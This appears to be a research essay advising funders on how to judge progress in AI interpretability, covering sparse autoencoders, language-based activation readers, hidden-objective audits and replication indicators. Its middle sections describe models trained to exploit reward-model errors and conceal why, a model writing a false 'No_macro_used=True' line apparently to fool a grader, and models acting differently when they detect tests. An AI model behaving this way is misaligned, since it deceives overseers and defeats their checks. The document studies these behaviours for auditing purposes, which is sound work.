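Here p₁ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on the first token, and so on. A feature that responds to one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. Average entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random networks. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, since a meaningless feature that responds to everything would also score highly, as the noise control did. Researchers should therefore report it together with the description score.

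Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later randomized part of the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on real activations but limited how much part of each SAE could learn. One version kept its feature directions at random values, another kept its detectors random, and a third could move its directions only a limited distance from a random start. If the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned a model's concepts, these versions should score much worse than fully trained SAEs.

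| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Fit of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classification with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Precise editing of facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The small differences cast doubt on the scores, since a reviewer who saw only the left-hand column would probably think the SAEs had worked. However, the "partly random" SAEs could still learn a lot. In the third version, each direction could turn about 37 degrees from its starting point. Unrelated directions are almost at right angles in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, so a turn of that size leaves room to learn a good deal about a real concept. The other two versions are stricter, but training could still change the parts that were not frozen.

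### Known-answer tests with planted features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added about 20 of them together to make each data point. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model, and counted how many of the 3,200 features each design recovered.

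| SAE design | All features equally common | Some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the second condition, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data, so researchers could not tell from reconstruction which had found more of the features. This helps explain why researchers learned so little from the steady fall in reconstruction error between 2023 and 2025. The designs also recovered mainly the most common features. The most common feature appeared in about 1 data point in 16, and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. This bias toward common features is a serious weakness for safety work, where the concept that matters may be one the model rarely uses.

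The near-perfect result for TopK shows that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The test is also unusually hard, with 32 features per dimension, all unrelated to one another. Concepts in a real model may be fewer or better organized. Even so, a method should be able to pass a test in which the data exactly follow the theory behind it.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) uses real language models and tasks whose intermediate steps researchers can specify. One part tests how well each method finds where a model stores a particular intermediate result. A method trained on labeled examples did best. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons, which fits the later findings about neurons.

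### Tools that describe activity in words

An SAE produces thousands of features that someone has to label. An **activation oracle** avoids this step by answering questions about an activation in ordinary language. Researchers build one by training a language model to answer questions about a fact they already know about a conversation, such as a hidden instruction, given only an activation from that conversation.

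The main danger is that the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, small changes in wording moved the scores by up to about 10%. When they asked one oracle why a model had given its answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was simple, so better-trained oracles may do this less often.

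A **natural language autoencoder (NLA)** doesn't need questions. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbalizer* receives one activation, h, and writes a description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better estimates.

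Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on written summaries, because otherwise the verbalizer produced nonsense. The estimates explained about 30–40% of the variation in the activations after this initial training and 60–80% at the end of training.

This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code that reads like English but means something else. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered descriptions, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

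The descriptions still contain many false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer might name a specific source that the text never mentions. These errors did not become rarer during training, even though reconstruction improved, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is accurate.

Claims about general themes are right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to settle individual cases. The researchers found these patterns in claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check against the text. The patterns are much less certain to hold for claims about what the model is doing internally, which are the claims researchers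 need the tool for.

One way to check a claim about a model's internal activity is to change that activity and see what happens. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to say "mouse", used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. About half the time, the model no longer rhymed with "rabbit", most often ending with "mouse" or "house" instead.

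The steering may simply have promoted the word "mouse", because the researchers had written it into the description. A second experiment avoids this problem. A hidden instruction rewarded even numbers, and the model gave them even when a user asked for an odd number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without telling the model which number to give, it gave odd numbers more often. Random steering vectors had less effect. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using, at least in a toy problem.

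### The J-lens

Anthropic's J-lens, from 2026, turns an activation into a list of words. The J stands for Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Researchers calculate this table at many positions in many texts and average the results. They then use it roughly like this:

word scores = average table × activation

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (2, 1), and the table's entries are (0.5, 0.1) for "Paris" and (0.1, 0.4) for "London". "Paris" scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.1 and "London" scores 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6. The activation therefore pushes the model more strongly toward saying "Paris".

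The J-lens produces its list using only arithmetic, but a person who reads the list can make up a story to explain it. "London" and "bridge" might reflect a city, a song or a news report. The averaged table may also be a poor guide to a particular text, even without the noise problem that Anthropic is still fixing.

*Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) tests the J-lens by running it in reverse, calculating a steering vector from a few words related to a behavior. For comparison, Makwana used a vector that other researchers had derived by a more resource-intensive method, from a model retrained to answer in capital letters. His method worked very well for simple behaviors such as writing in capitals, which a user can also get by prompting the model, but it was unreliable for behaviors that a few words could not capture. This was one person's test of a small model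 on a laptop.

A known-answer test would be more informative. Researchers could ask the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and count how often the lens shows "Texas" before the model answers. They could compare that count with the one from the older logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer. They should also run both lenses on questions that don't require identifying Texas, to see how often "Texas" appears when it shouldn't.

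### Searching for a hidden objective

In the most realistic known-answer tests, researchers train a secret into a model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in its *reward model*, the automated judge that scores answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide the reason.

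Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Reading outputs was not enough for the fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, but the successful teams could search the training data as well as use SAEs. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning rather than exact words, was a good baseline. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized.

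Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with an AI agent as the investigator. They varied the agent's tools and its access to the training data, and counted it a success if the agent found that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Did SAEs help? | Did NLAs help? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | No | No, search alone did well |
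| All stages | No | Yes |

The first row is the best evidence so far that an interpretability tool can add something beyond reading outputs, because the NLA let the agent succeed when its only other source of evidence was conversation. The third row is less impressive. Agents that could search all the data did worse than those that could search only the first stage, apparently because they assumed that the problem came from later training and looked there. Telling them to search the first stage as well might have helped as much as the NLA did, and would have taken almost no effort.

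The NLA's answer may also have come from its verbalizer's weights instead of the activation. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. A placebo test could settle this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. If it also mentions reward models then, the answer is coming from its weights. In that case, the verbalizer could still help an auditor find what the altered model conceals, but its description would be poor evidence of what the activation contained at that point in the conversation.

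There are other reasons for caution. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agent found. The researchers also changed the scoring rules from an earlier exercise to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was reasonable because the old rules ignored such evidence, but graders who don't know which tools the agent used should repeat the scoring.

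*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger sample than a single model. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behavior. The most effective tools used other language models to write many varied prompts that draw out revealing outputs. These tools don't look inside the model, so the simpler approach again worked better than interpretability.

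The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and training models not to confess made auditing harder. Success on planted secrets may therefore be weak evidence of how well the tools find problems that arise by accident. Shone and Dunlap instead compare each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, but it requires a copy of the model from before the problem appeared.

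### Uses in laboratories' safety assessments

Anthropic used NLAs when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For a prompt that mentioned vodka, the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user even before that mention, and well before the model replied. The researchers guessed that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

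A short program that compared the language of each prompt with the language of its response would have found the same examples. But somebody had to think of looking for them, and the team got the idea from the NLA. We can't tell how long they would have taken without the NLA.

In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The transcript showed this, but not whether the model had planned to deceive the user. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and a separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had not planned to deceive.

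A simpler experiment could test part of this explanation by giving the model problems too hard to solve without the calculator. If the model was relying on its own answer before, it should now report the calculator's result. The result would not show whether the model had planned a deception, which is harder to learn from behavior.

An assessment of Claude Mythos Preview raised a similar question. The model used macros after being told not to, then added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so. A careful reader of the program would have caught the false statement, but the NLA's descriptions added a likely motive. Researchers could also have investigated that motive without the NLA, by removing every sign of a grader and checking whether the false line still appeared.

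The most consequential use is checking the safety tests themselves, because good results are less reassuring if a model behaves well because it detects a test. In 2025, while assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals related to being tested and found that the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs of test awareness in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. In 10 of the evaluations, they found signs in more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing, so people who read only its outputs would have missed these signs.

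These figures are sensitive to small errors. The researchers took descriptions at 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any of them referred to a test. If 1 description in 1,000 does so wrongly, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) will be false alarms, and if 5 in 1,000 do, 22% will be. In ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts, and both were about designing evaluations, so false alarms seem rare there. They could be more common on exam questions, which look like tests whether or not the model treats them that way.

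To check the measure, the researchers rewrote test questions to sound like real requests, and signs of awareness became less common or stayed the same. But this would also happen if the verbalizer's output only reflected the style of the question. A steering experiment is more convincing because it left the questions unchanged. When the researchers strengthened the model's internal signals of being tested, the NLA's output showed more signs of awareness, and when they weakened those signals, it showed fewer. The researchers treat the results as a way to compare evaluations, and do not claim that 20% on their measure means a 20% belief.

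They also accept that simpler methods might work. One is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, though it might work out the answer only when asked, or lie. Another is to train a linear probe to tell test prompts from real ones. Because linear probes detected harmful intent so well, a laboratory should try one before using an NLA, and should check that the probe isn't just reacting to the style of the prompts.

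Reading outputs may also become a weaker baseline as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Examining models' internals would then become more valuable, but the newer tools would still have to outperform linear probes, which also use those internals.

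## Indicators a funder could collect for interpretability

The researchers who ran the checks in the last two sections chose which tools to test and which results to publish. A funder who wants to compare two programs, or one program in two different years, needs the same kinds of evidence on a regular schedule. Seven indicators cover most of it:

1. The hit rate of registered predictions.
2. The margin over the best simple method.
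3. Survival under placebo tests.
4. Replication by outside teams.
5. Reuse of earlier findings.
6. Transfer to new models.
7. Decisions that a result changed.

All of these take some work to collect, which is why funders often fall back on numbers they already have.

### Why paper counts, citations and "disruption" mislead

The number of papers a field publishes mostly tracks how many people it employs. Citations show what researchers notice, and in a large field they tend to notice the same things. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that published many papers a year, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well cited, and new papers rarely joined the most-cited group. Chu and Evans suspect that researchers who can't keep up with new papers fall back on familiar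 work. The most-cited group could also be stable because a field got its foundations right, and citation counts alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The "disruption" index is a more ambitious attempt to get quality out of citations. It asks whether later researchers who cite a paper still cite the work that the paper built on:

Disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its references. If A = 6, B = 2 and C = 2, the index is 0.4. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index for about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and found a steep decline over several decades.

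In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) attributed the decline to flaws in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and C are both zero, so the paper scores the maximum of 1 once anyone cites it. Such papers were more common among older work, and most of them did have references that the database had missed. In what amounts to a placebo test, Holst and colleagues also found that random citation behavior reproduced the decline. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains when they exclude papers with no listed references. The index is a poor tool for judging interpretability whoever is right about science as a whole, because Park and colleagues measured it five years after publication, and much of the work a funder wants to judge is newer than that.

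### Registered predictions

A team that preregisters a prediction can also state how likely it thinks the outcome is, such as a 70% chance that switching off a certain group of neurons will stop a model from rhyming. Psychologists adopted preregistration after many of their findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes it among the reforms interpretability could learn from. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a project that fixed numerical pass marks before the analysis. It credits three of the project's most useful results to the pass marks, because a claim that missed its mark had plainly failed and nobody could restate it in a weaker form.

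The raw hit rate can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. Suppose that switching off a component changes a model's behavior in only 4 of 20 experiments. Someone who always predicts "no change" is right 80% of the time. The *Brier score* handles this better. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the forecast is a probability and the outcome is 1 if the change happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always forecasting a 20% chance of change scores 0.16 here, and lower is better. If a team scores 0.10, its skill relative to that baseline is:

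Skill = 1 − (0.10 ÷ 0.16) = 0.375

A skill of zero means the team predicted results no better than someone who knew only how often such experiments have an effect. Skill that stays well above zero as the experiments become less familiar would suggest progress. Skill near zero, or a team that stops registering predictions, would suggest decline.

Registered predictions are unusually easy to fake in interpretability. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, researchers can observe a network exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. A team that has the model can therefore run an experiment before registering its "prediction", and the date stamp would not show this. The remedy is for the team to file its explanation before an outsider chooses the experiments.

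### Margins and placebo tests

One indicator is an interpretability tool's margin over the best simple method, which is the tool's score minus the simple method's. Researchers should also report the hours and computing each method took. It's a good sign if the margin lasts as people improve the simple method, and a bad sign if it disappears whenever someone builds a stronger one, as happened with sparse autoencoders, or if the tool's makers keep moving to new tasks.

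The obvious ways to inflate a method's margin over a baseline are to put little effort into the baseline and to choose favorable tasks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), existing work often reports results on carefully selected examples or on capabilities where a method does well, and different methods come with incompatible metrics, which makes their progress hard to compare. A funder can prevent much of this by choosing the tasks itself and paying a separate team to try to beat the method with the baseline.

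For placebo tests, a funder should collect the rate of false finds and compare it with the rate of finds in the real network. A widening gap suggests progress. A team could widen the gap artificially by choosing a weak placebo, such as pure noise, that almost any method would pass, so an outsider should choose the placebo too.

### Replication, reuse and transfer

Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of repetition. A result is *reproducible* if the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer, *robust* if other reasonable analyses of the data give the same answer, and *replicable* if new data do. In the social sciences, researchers precisely reproduced only 54% of the 143 papers they tested, and 77% of those that shared both data and code.

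Reproducibility should be close to 100% when an interpretability team shares its code and model, so a lower figure would be a warning of poor basic care. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) favors evaluations based on executing the research, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for reviewers to keep checking claims collaboratively. Robustness and replicability are more informative because they test whether a result holds with other prompts, other texts or another team's choices. A funder should define success in advance and draw the claims to test at random from a program's main results, since a team that picks its own will pick the safe ones.

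Reuse of findings is harder to count than citations. A funder could sample later papers that cite a finding and ask a reader whether each paper's main result would fail if the finding were false. A citation in an introduction would not count as reuse, and neither would using the same software. The share of papers that depend on the finding should rise as a field accumulates results. If citations rise but this share doesn't, researchers are probably sharing a vocabulary more than a body of knowledge. Authors could exaggerate their dependence on a colleague's work, so the reader should have no close ties to them.

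Transfer to new models matters because developers replace models every few months. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines which parts of a claim about one model should hold in another, and proposes criteria for identifying the mechanisms most likely to carry over. A funder can measure transfer by freezing a method, applying it to a newer model and calculating how much of its margin over a baseline remains. If a detector beat the baseline by 20 points on the old model and by 5 on the new one, it has kept a quarter of its advantage. The new model should come from another developer, because two versions of the same model may be so alike that transfer is trivial.

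### Decisions changed

This indicator is the closest to the goal of a funder whose purpose is safety. Before anyone consults the tool, the people responsible log what they would do, such as release a model or retrain it. After seeing the tool's results, they log what they did, and later whether it turned out to be right. The funder can then compare this log with one of decisions made using only simpler methods.

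Without the first entry, a laboratory can credit the tool with a decision the laboratory had already made. A changed decision is not necessarily better, since false alarms also change what people do. A tool that changes few decisions may still be valuable if they are important, so a funder should read the log entries as well as count them.

### CASP, a blind contest

An institution can collect such evidence for a whole field at once. The best example is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest biologists have run every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and contestants try to calculate the shape from the sequence. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that the field needed a contest because researchers in the early 1990s were reporting rapid advances,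 but their methods worked less well in practice than hoped. Some of the successes may have been "predictions" of structures they already knew.

The contest prevents this in three steps:

1. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure give the organizers its sequence.
2. Contestants submit their models before the structure is public.
3. Independent assessors compare the models with the measured structure without knowing who submitted them.

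The main score averages the percentages of the model's carbon atoms (counting one per amino acid) that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. If the percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 77.5. A score near 20 means the model is mostly random, a score near 50 means the overall shape is right, and a score above 95 means the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

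| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Essentially random models of proteins with no known relatives |
| 2002–2016 | Little overall progress |
| 2018 | Best scores on hard proteins rose from about 40 to over 60 |
| 2020 | DeepMind's AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4 |
| 2022 | Small gain for single proteins, huge gain for protein complexes |
| 2024 | Almost no change for single proteins, and poor results for RNA |

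Protein structure prediction scores were flat before 2018 because the methods had stalled. They were flat again after 2022 because, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), most models of single proteins were probably as close to the measurements as experimental error allows. An indicator therefore needs a known upper limit as well as a baseline.

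The first flat period also shows the limits of a scoreboard. From about 2010, researchers had a much better way to work out which parts of a protein touch, by looking for mutations that tend to occur together across related proteins. This work led to the gains of 2018, but the overall scores barely moved for years, so a reviewer in 2014 who looked only at the scores would have missed the advance.

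AlphaFold2's results in the 2020 CASP contest were so good that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas and colleagues had tried for almost a decade to solve one protein's structure from their data and failed, so nobody could have known the answer. They solved it easily with AlphaFold2's model. For the same protein, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups had submitted the output of one public program as their best answer. Organizers should therefore enter public tools themselves, as CASP's organizers did with AlphaFold3 in 2024, to see what each group adds to them.

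Old contests cannot replace new ones. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* describes a benchmark on which current language models beat the best automated methods of the early CASP rounds. Many people suspect the models had memorized the answers, which have been public for years.

The organizers also shift the contest toward problems that methods still fail on. The latest round includes antibodies bound to their targets, RNA, and proteins that change shape (CASP, 2026). Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua on November 30 that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing center in Tianjin had come first in several tasks. Their article gives rankings without scores, so readers can't tell from it whether the methods improved.

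A similar contest for interpretability would face one difficulty that CASP does not, which is that contestants who have the model can find the answers by running the experiments themselves. The organizers could release a model, collect each team's explanation in a form that a computer can run, and only then choose the experiments. They would score the explanations' predictions alongside those of a few simple methods. The audits of models with hidden objectives are the closest thing so far, but their organizers planted the objectives, so success depends on how realistic those objectives were. CASP avoids this problem because its answers come from nature.

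### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Outside teams cannot replicate everything, so it would help to know which claims are doubtful. Anna Dreber, Colin Camerer and many colleagues used *prediction markets* to test whether other researchers can tell. Participants trade a contract that pays one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.70 is roughly a forecast of a 70% chance. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of four such projects, with 103 findings.

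The last column below adds a simple baseline, always guessing whichever outcome turned out to be more common.

| Findings from | Replicated | Markets correct | Baseline correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 38% | 70% | 63% |
| Experimental economics | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, classic and recent | 46% | 75% | 54% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 62% | 86% | 62% |
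| All four | 49% | 73% | 51% |

The markets were clearly informative overall, but in economics they did no better than assuming every finding would replicate. Their prices were also too high on average, at 0.63, when only 49% of the findings replicated. Simple surveys of the same people were right 66% of the time and are much easier to run.

The US defense research agency DARPA then paid for a far larger effort called SCORE, which published its main results in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. By the usual criterion, 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers replicated, and effects in the new data were typically less than half the original size. The replication rate depended heavily on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across the thirteen definitions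 they applied.

SCORE collected human forecasts through a market and structured group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports median accuracies of 73% and 68%. The project's press release gives 76% to 78% because it uses the best-performing way of scoring each method. With only 37 replications to check against, an accuracy of 73% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so these differences mean little.

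None of SCORE's three automated methods was consistently effective, so the Center for Open Science invited outside teams to try predicting which claims would replicate. A program that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The Center for Open Science reports that none of the 10 teams beat this in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and 8 of 15 did in the third, which drew on health research instead of SCORE's papers. The programs' ratings were still informative, since 61% of their top-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated. But many of their probabilities were too high. This looks like a failure to transfer to a new field, and a funder who had seen only the second round would have trusted the programs too much.

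A funder could ask 30 researchers to forecast whether each of 100 interpretability claims will hold up, then pay for replications of 20. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes using market prices to choose which studies to repeat. Some of the 20 should be chosen at random to test how accurate the forecasts are, because accurate forecasts in psychology don't guarantee accurate ones in interpretability. The funder should also include forecasters from neighboring fields, because interpretability researchers know one another well.

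SCORE's researchers found that measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another. That is a good reason to report the seven indicators separately, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

### Goodhart's law and proxy tasks

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The usual paraphrase, known as **Goodhart's law**, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

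Scores can mislead a funder even if no one cheats. Suppose that each team's score is the sum of its real progress and luck, and that the two vary equally among teams. If a funder picks the highest scorer, then on average only half of that team's lead over the average is real, and its score will probably fall next year. Cheating, or just working on whatever raises the score, makes this worse because it can increase the part of the score unrelated to progress.

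Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which now organizes its work around proxy tasks, accepts this risk. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any model that deceives strategically. The team defends proxy tasks on the grounds that its earlier measure, SAEs' reconstruction error, was a worse guide to progress. It judges a proxy by whether success at it would change the researchers' minds about progress toward the final goal, and it recommends looking regularly for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge.

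Some critics think this advice doesn't explain the hardest part, which is how researchers would notice that a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. Others object to the whole approach, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have named a useful task in advance, and that researchers who must show results on one every few weeks will avoid the questions that lead to breakthroughs. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

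A funder can partly answer the first criticism by keeping a second version of each task secret and using it only once a year. If scores on the public version rise from 60% to 90% while scores on the secret one stay at 60%, teams have learned little beyond the public version. This works only if the secret task is closer to the real goal, or at least different from the public one in ways that matter. The second criticism is right about some research, and a low score on these indicators is weak evidence against a project that nobody expected to produce a tool yet.

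### What funders ask for, and targets with dates

Funders' calls for proposals already contain some of these ideas. Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, listed interpretability benchmarks and practical uses of interpretability in its 2025 call for technical AI safety research. Schmidt Sciences has invited proposals for interpretability methods that detect and reduce deceptive behavior in models. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025, supports interpretability as one of many approaches. Applicants can see from these calls what to work on, but a funder also needs a baseline, a threshold and a date to judge afterwards whether the work succeeded.

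In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The deadline makes this goal more useful than a general promise because people will be able to say if it was missed. But Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most", and nobody has a complete list of model problems from which to calculate the share detected. A company could meet the target by counting only the problems it had found.

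A checkable prediction might be that by the end of 2027, auditors using interpretability will find at least 60% of the problems in 50 models they have never seen, raise false alarms on no more than 5% of clean models, and do clearly better than auditors who don't use it. The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone could check the result. At least some of the problems should have arisen by accident.

### A sample scorecard

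A scorecard needs to judge interpretability against a single purpose, which here is detecting and correcting dangerous behavior. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given context. The evidence comes from the studies in the last two sections.

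| Indicator | Evidence up to December 2026 | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Registered predictions | Google DeepMind's team expected SAE classifiers to handle unfamiliar data better, and they mostly did not | No data on hit rate |
| Margin over simple methods | SAEs added nothing on average over 113 classification tasks; natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped audit one model when the auditor had no training data | Poor for SAEs, promising for NLAs |
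| Placebo tests | SAE description scores overlapped for trained and random versions of a large model; steering with NLAs beat random steering | Mixed |
| Outside replication | inneratom-ai recounted the neurons Goodfire's model needs and got 18% instead of 7.8%, after including a part Goodfire had left out | No data on rate |
| Reuse | Nobody has counted how many results depend on earlier ones | No data |
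| Transfer | Induction heads recurred in many larger language models; only 1–5% of neurons matched across retrained copies of GPT-2 | Mixed, and no data on detection tools |
| Decisions changed | NLA descriptions led Anthropic to faulty training examples | One case, no log |

Four of the seven rows have no usable rate, and the evidence in the transfer row concerns explanation more than detection. The two rows with the best evidence suggest that SAEs were a disappointing tool for this purpose and that NLAs deserve harder tests. They are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because researchers tested the tools that interested them.

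*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. No family passes on all three. SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are expert judgments rather than measured rates, but they also suggest that replication is a weakness.

The gaps would not be hard to fill. If teams registered 50 predictions and 70% came true, the margin of error would be about 13 points. That is enough to distinguish the record from coin-flipping, but not from a baseline that is right 65% of the time. A decision log takes very little work, but only the laboratories can keep one, and they would have to let outsiders read it.

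## From a verdict to a funding decision

A funder who has completed the scorecard must still decide what to do about a bad result. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought Lakatos had no acceptable answer. If funders stop supporting every program judged to be degenerating, they will end some that would have recovered, as Prout's did. Lakatos had criticized Popper for a rule that would have eliminated some of the best science, and his own rule would then have the same fault. But if nothing follows from the verdict, there is little point in reaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a police force that may call people criminals but can never arrest anyone.

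### Appraisal and advice

Lakatos replied in a 1971 essay that Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused appraising a program with advising people what to do about it. He thought scientists could rationally stay with a degenerating program even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they did not deny its poor record. Playing a risky game can be rational, he wrote, but "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk".

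In the next paragraph he gave advice after all. He wrote that journal editors should reject papers from scientists who stick to a degenerating program, and that research foundations "should refuse money", so these scientists can mostly continue only in private. He added in a footnote that such decisions take common sense and that there must be a way to appeal against them.

Farrell (1998), in *Feyerabend's Epistemological Anarchism and Values-Based Rationality*, objected that nothing in Lakatos's philosophy justifies either "should", and that researchers who can't publish or get funding are in no position to appeal. The first objection matters less to a funder than to a philosopher, because a foundation's limited budget and its purpose are reason enough to prefer one program to another. The second is harder to answer, since a program without money can't produce the result that would overturn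 the verdict.

Musgrave (1976), in *Method or Madness?*, suggested advising the scientific community instead of individual scientists. As Farrell explains it, most scientists should work on the program that looks best and fewer on a degenerating one, but nobody has to tell a particular person to leave. Egeland (2022), in *Theories of Independent Intelligences as a Lakatosian Research Program*, applies this idea to the theory that people have several separate intelligences. Egeland judges that program degenerating but recommends that progressing programs get "most, but not all" of a community's resources. *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (1978), a reply to Musgrave, questioned the premises of his argument but also rejected the view that a methodology gives no advice.

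Lakatos died in February 1974 without writing his planned answer to Feyerabend. Motterlini (2013), who edited their letters, thinks the answer can be reconstructed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the letters contain no counterargument and the problem is still open. Musgrave's suggestion is the most useful for a funder because a program that gets a bad verdict receives a smaller share of the funding, which it can survive. The suggestion doesn't specify how small that share should be.

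### Three judgments and the evidence at the time

Peter Urbach's 1974 verdict against the environmental explanation of group differences in IQ looked wrong thirteen years later, when James Flynn reported large gains between generations. Flynn recalls that several scholars had found gains before him but tended to attribute them to a particular group, nation or kind of test. (As early as 1948, Read Tuddenham had compared American soldiers from the two world wars.) Each explanation was reasonable alone, but a reviewer who had listed the cases together would have seen the same anomaly explained differently each time.

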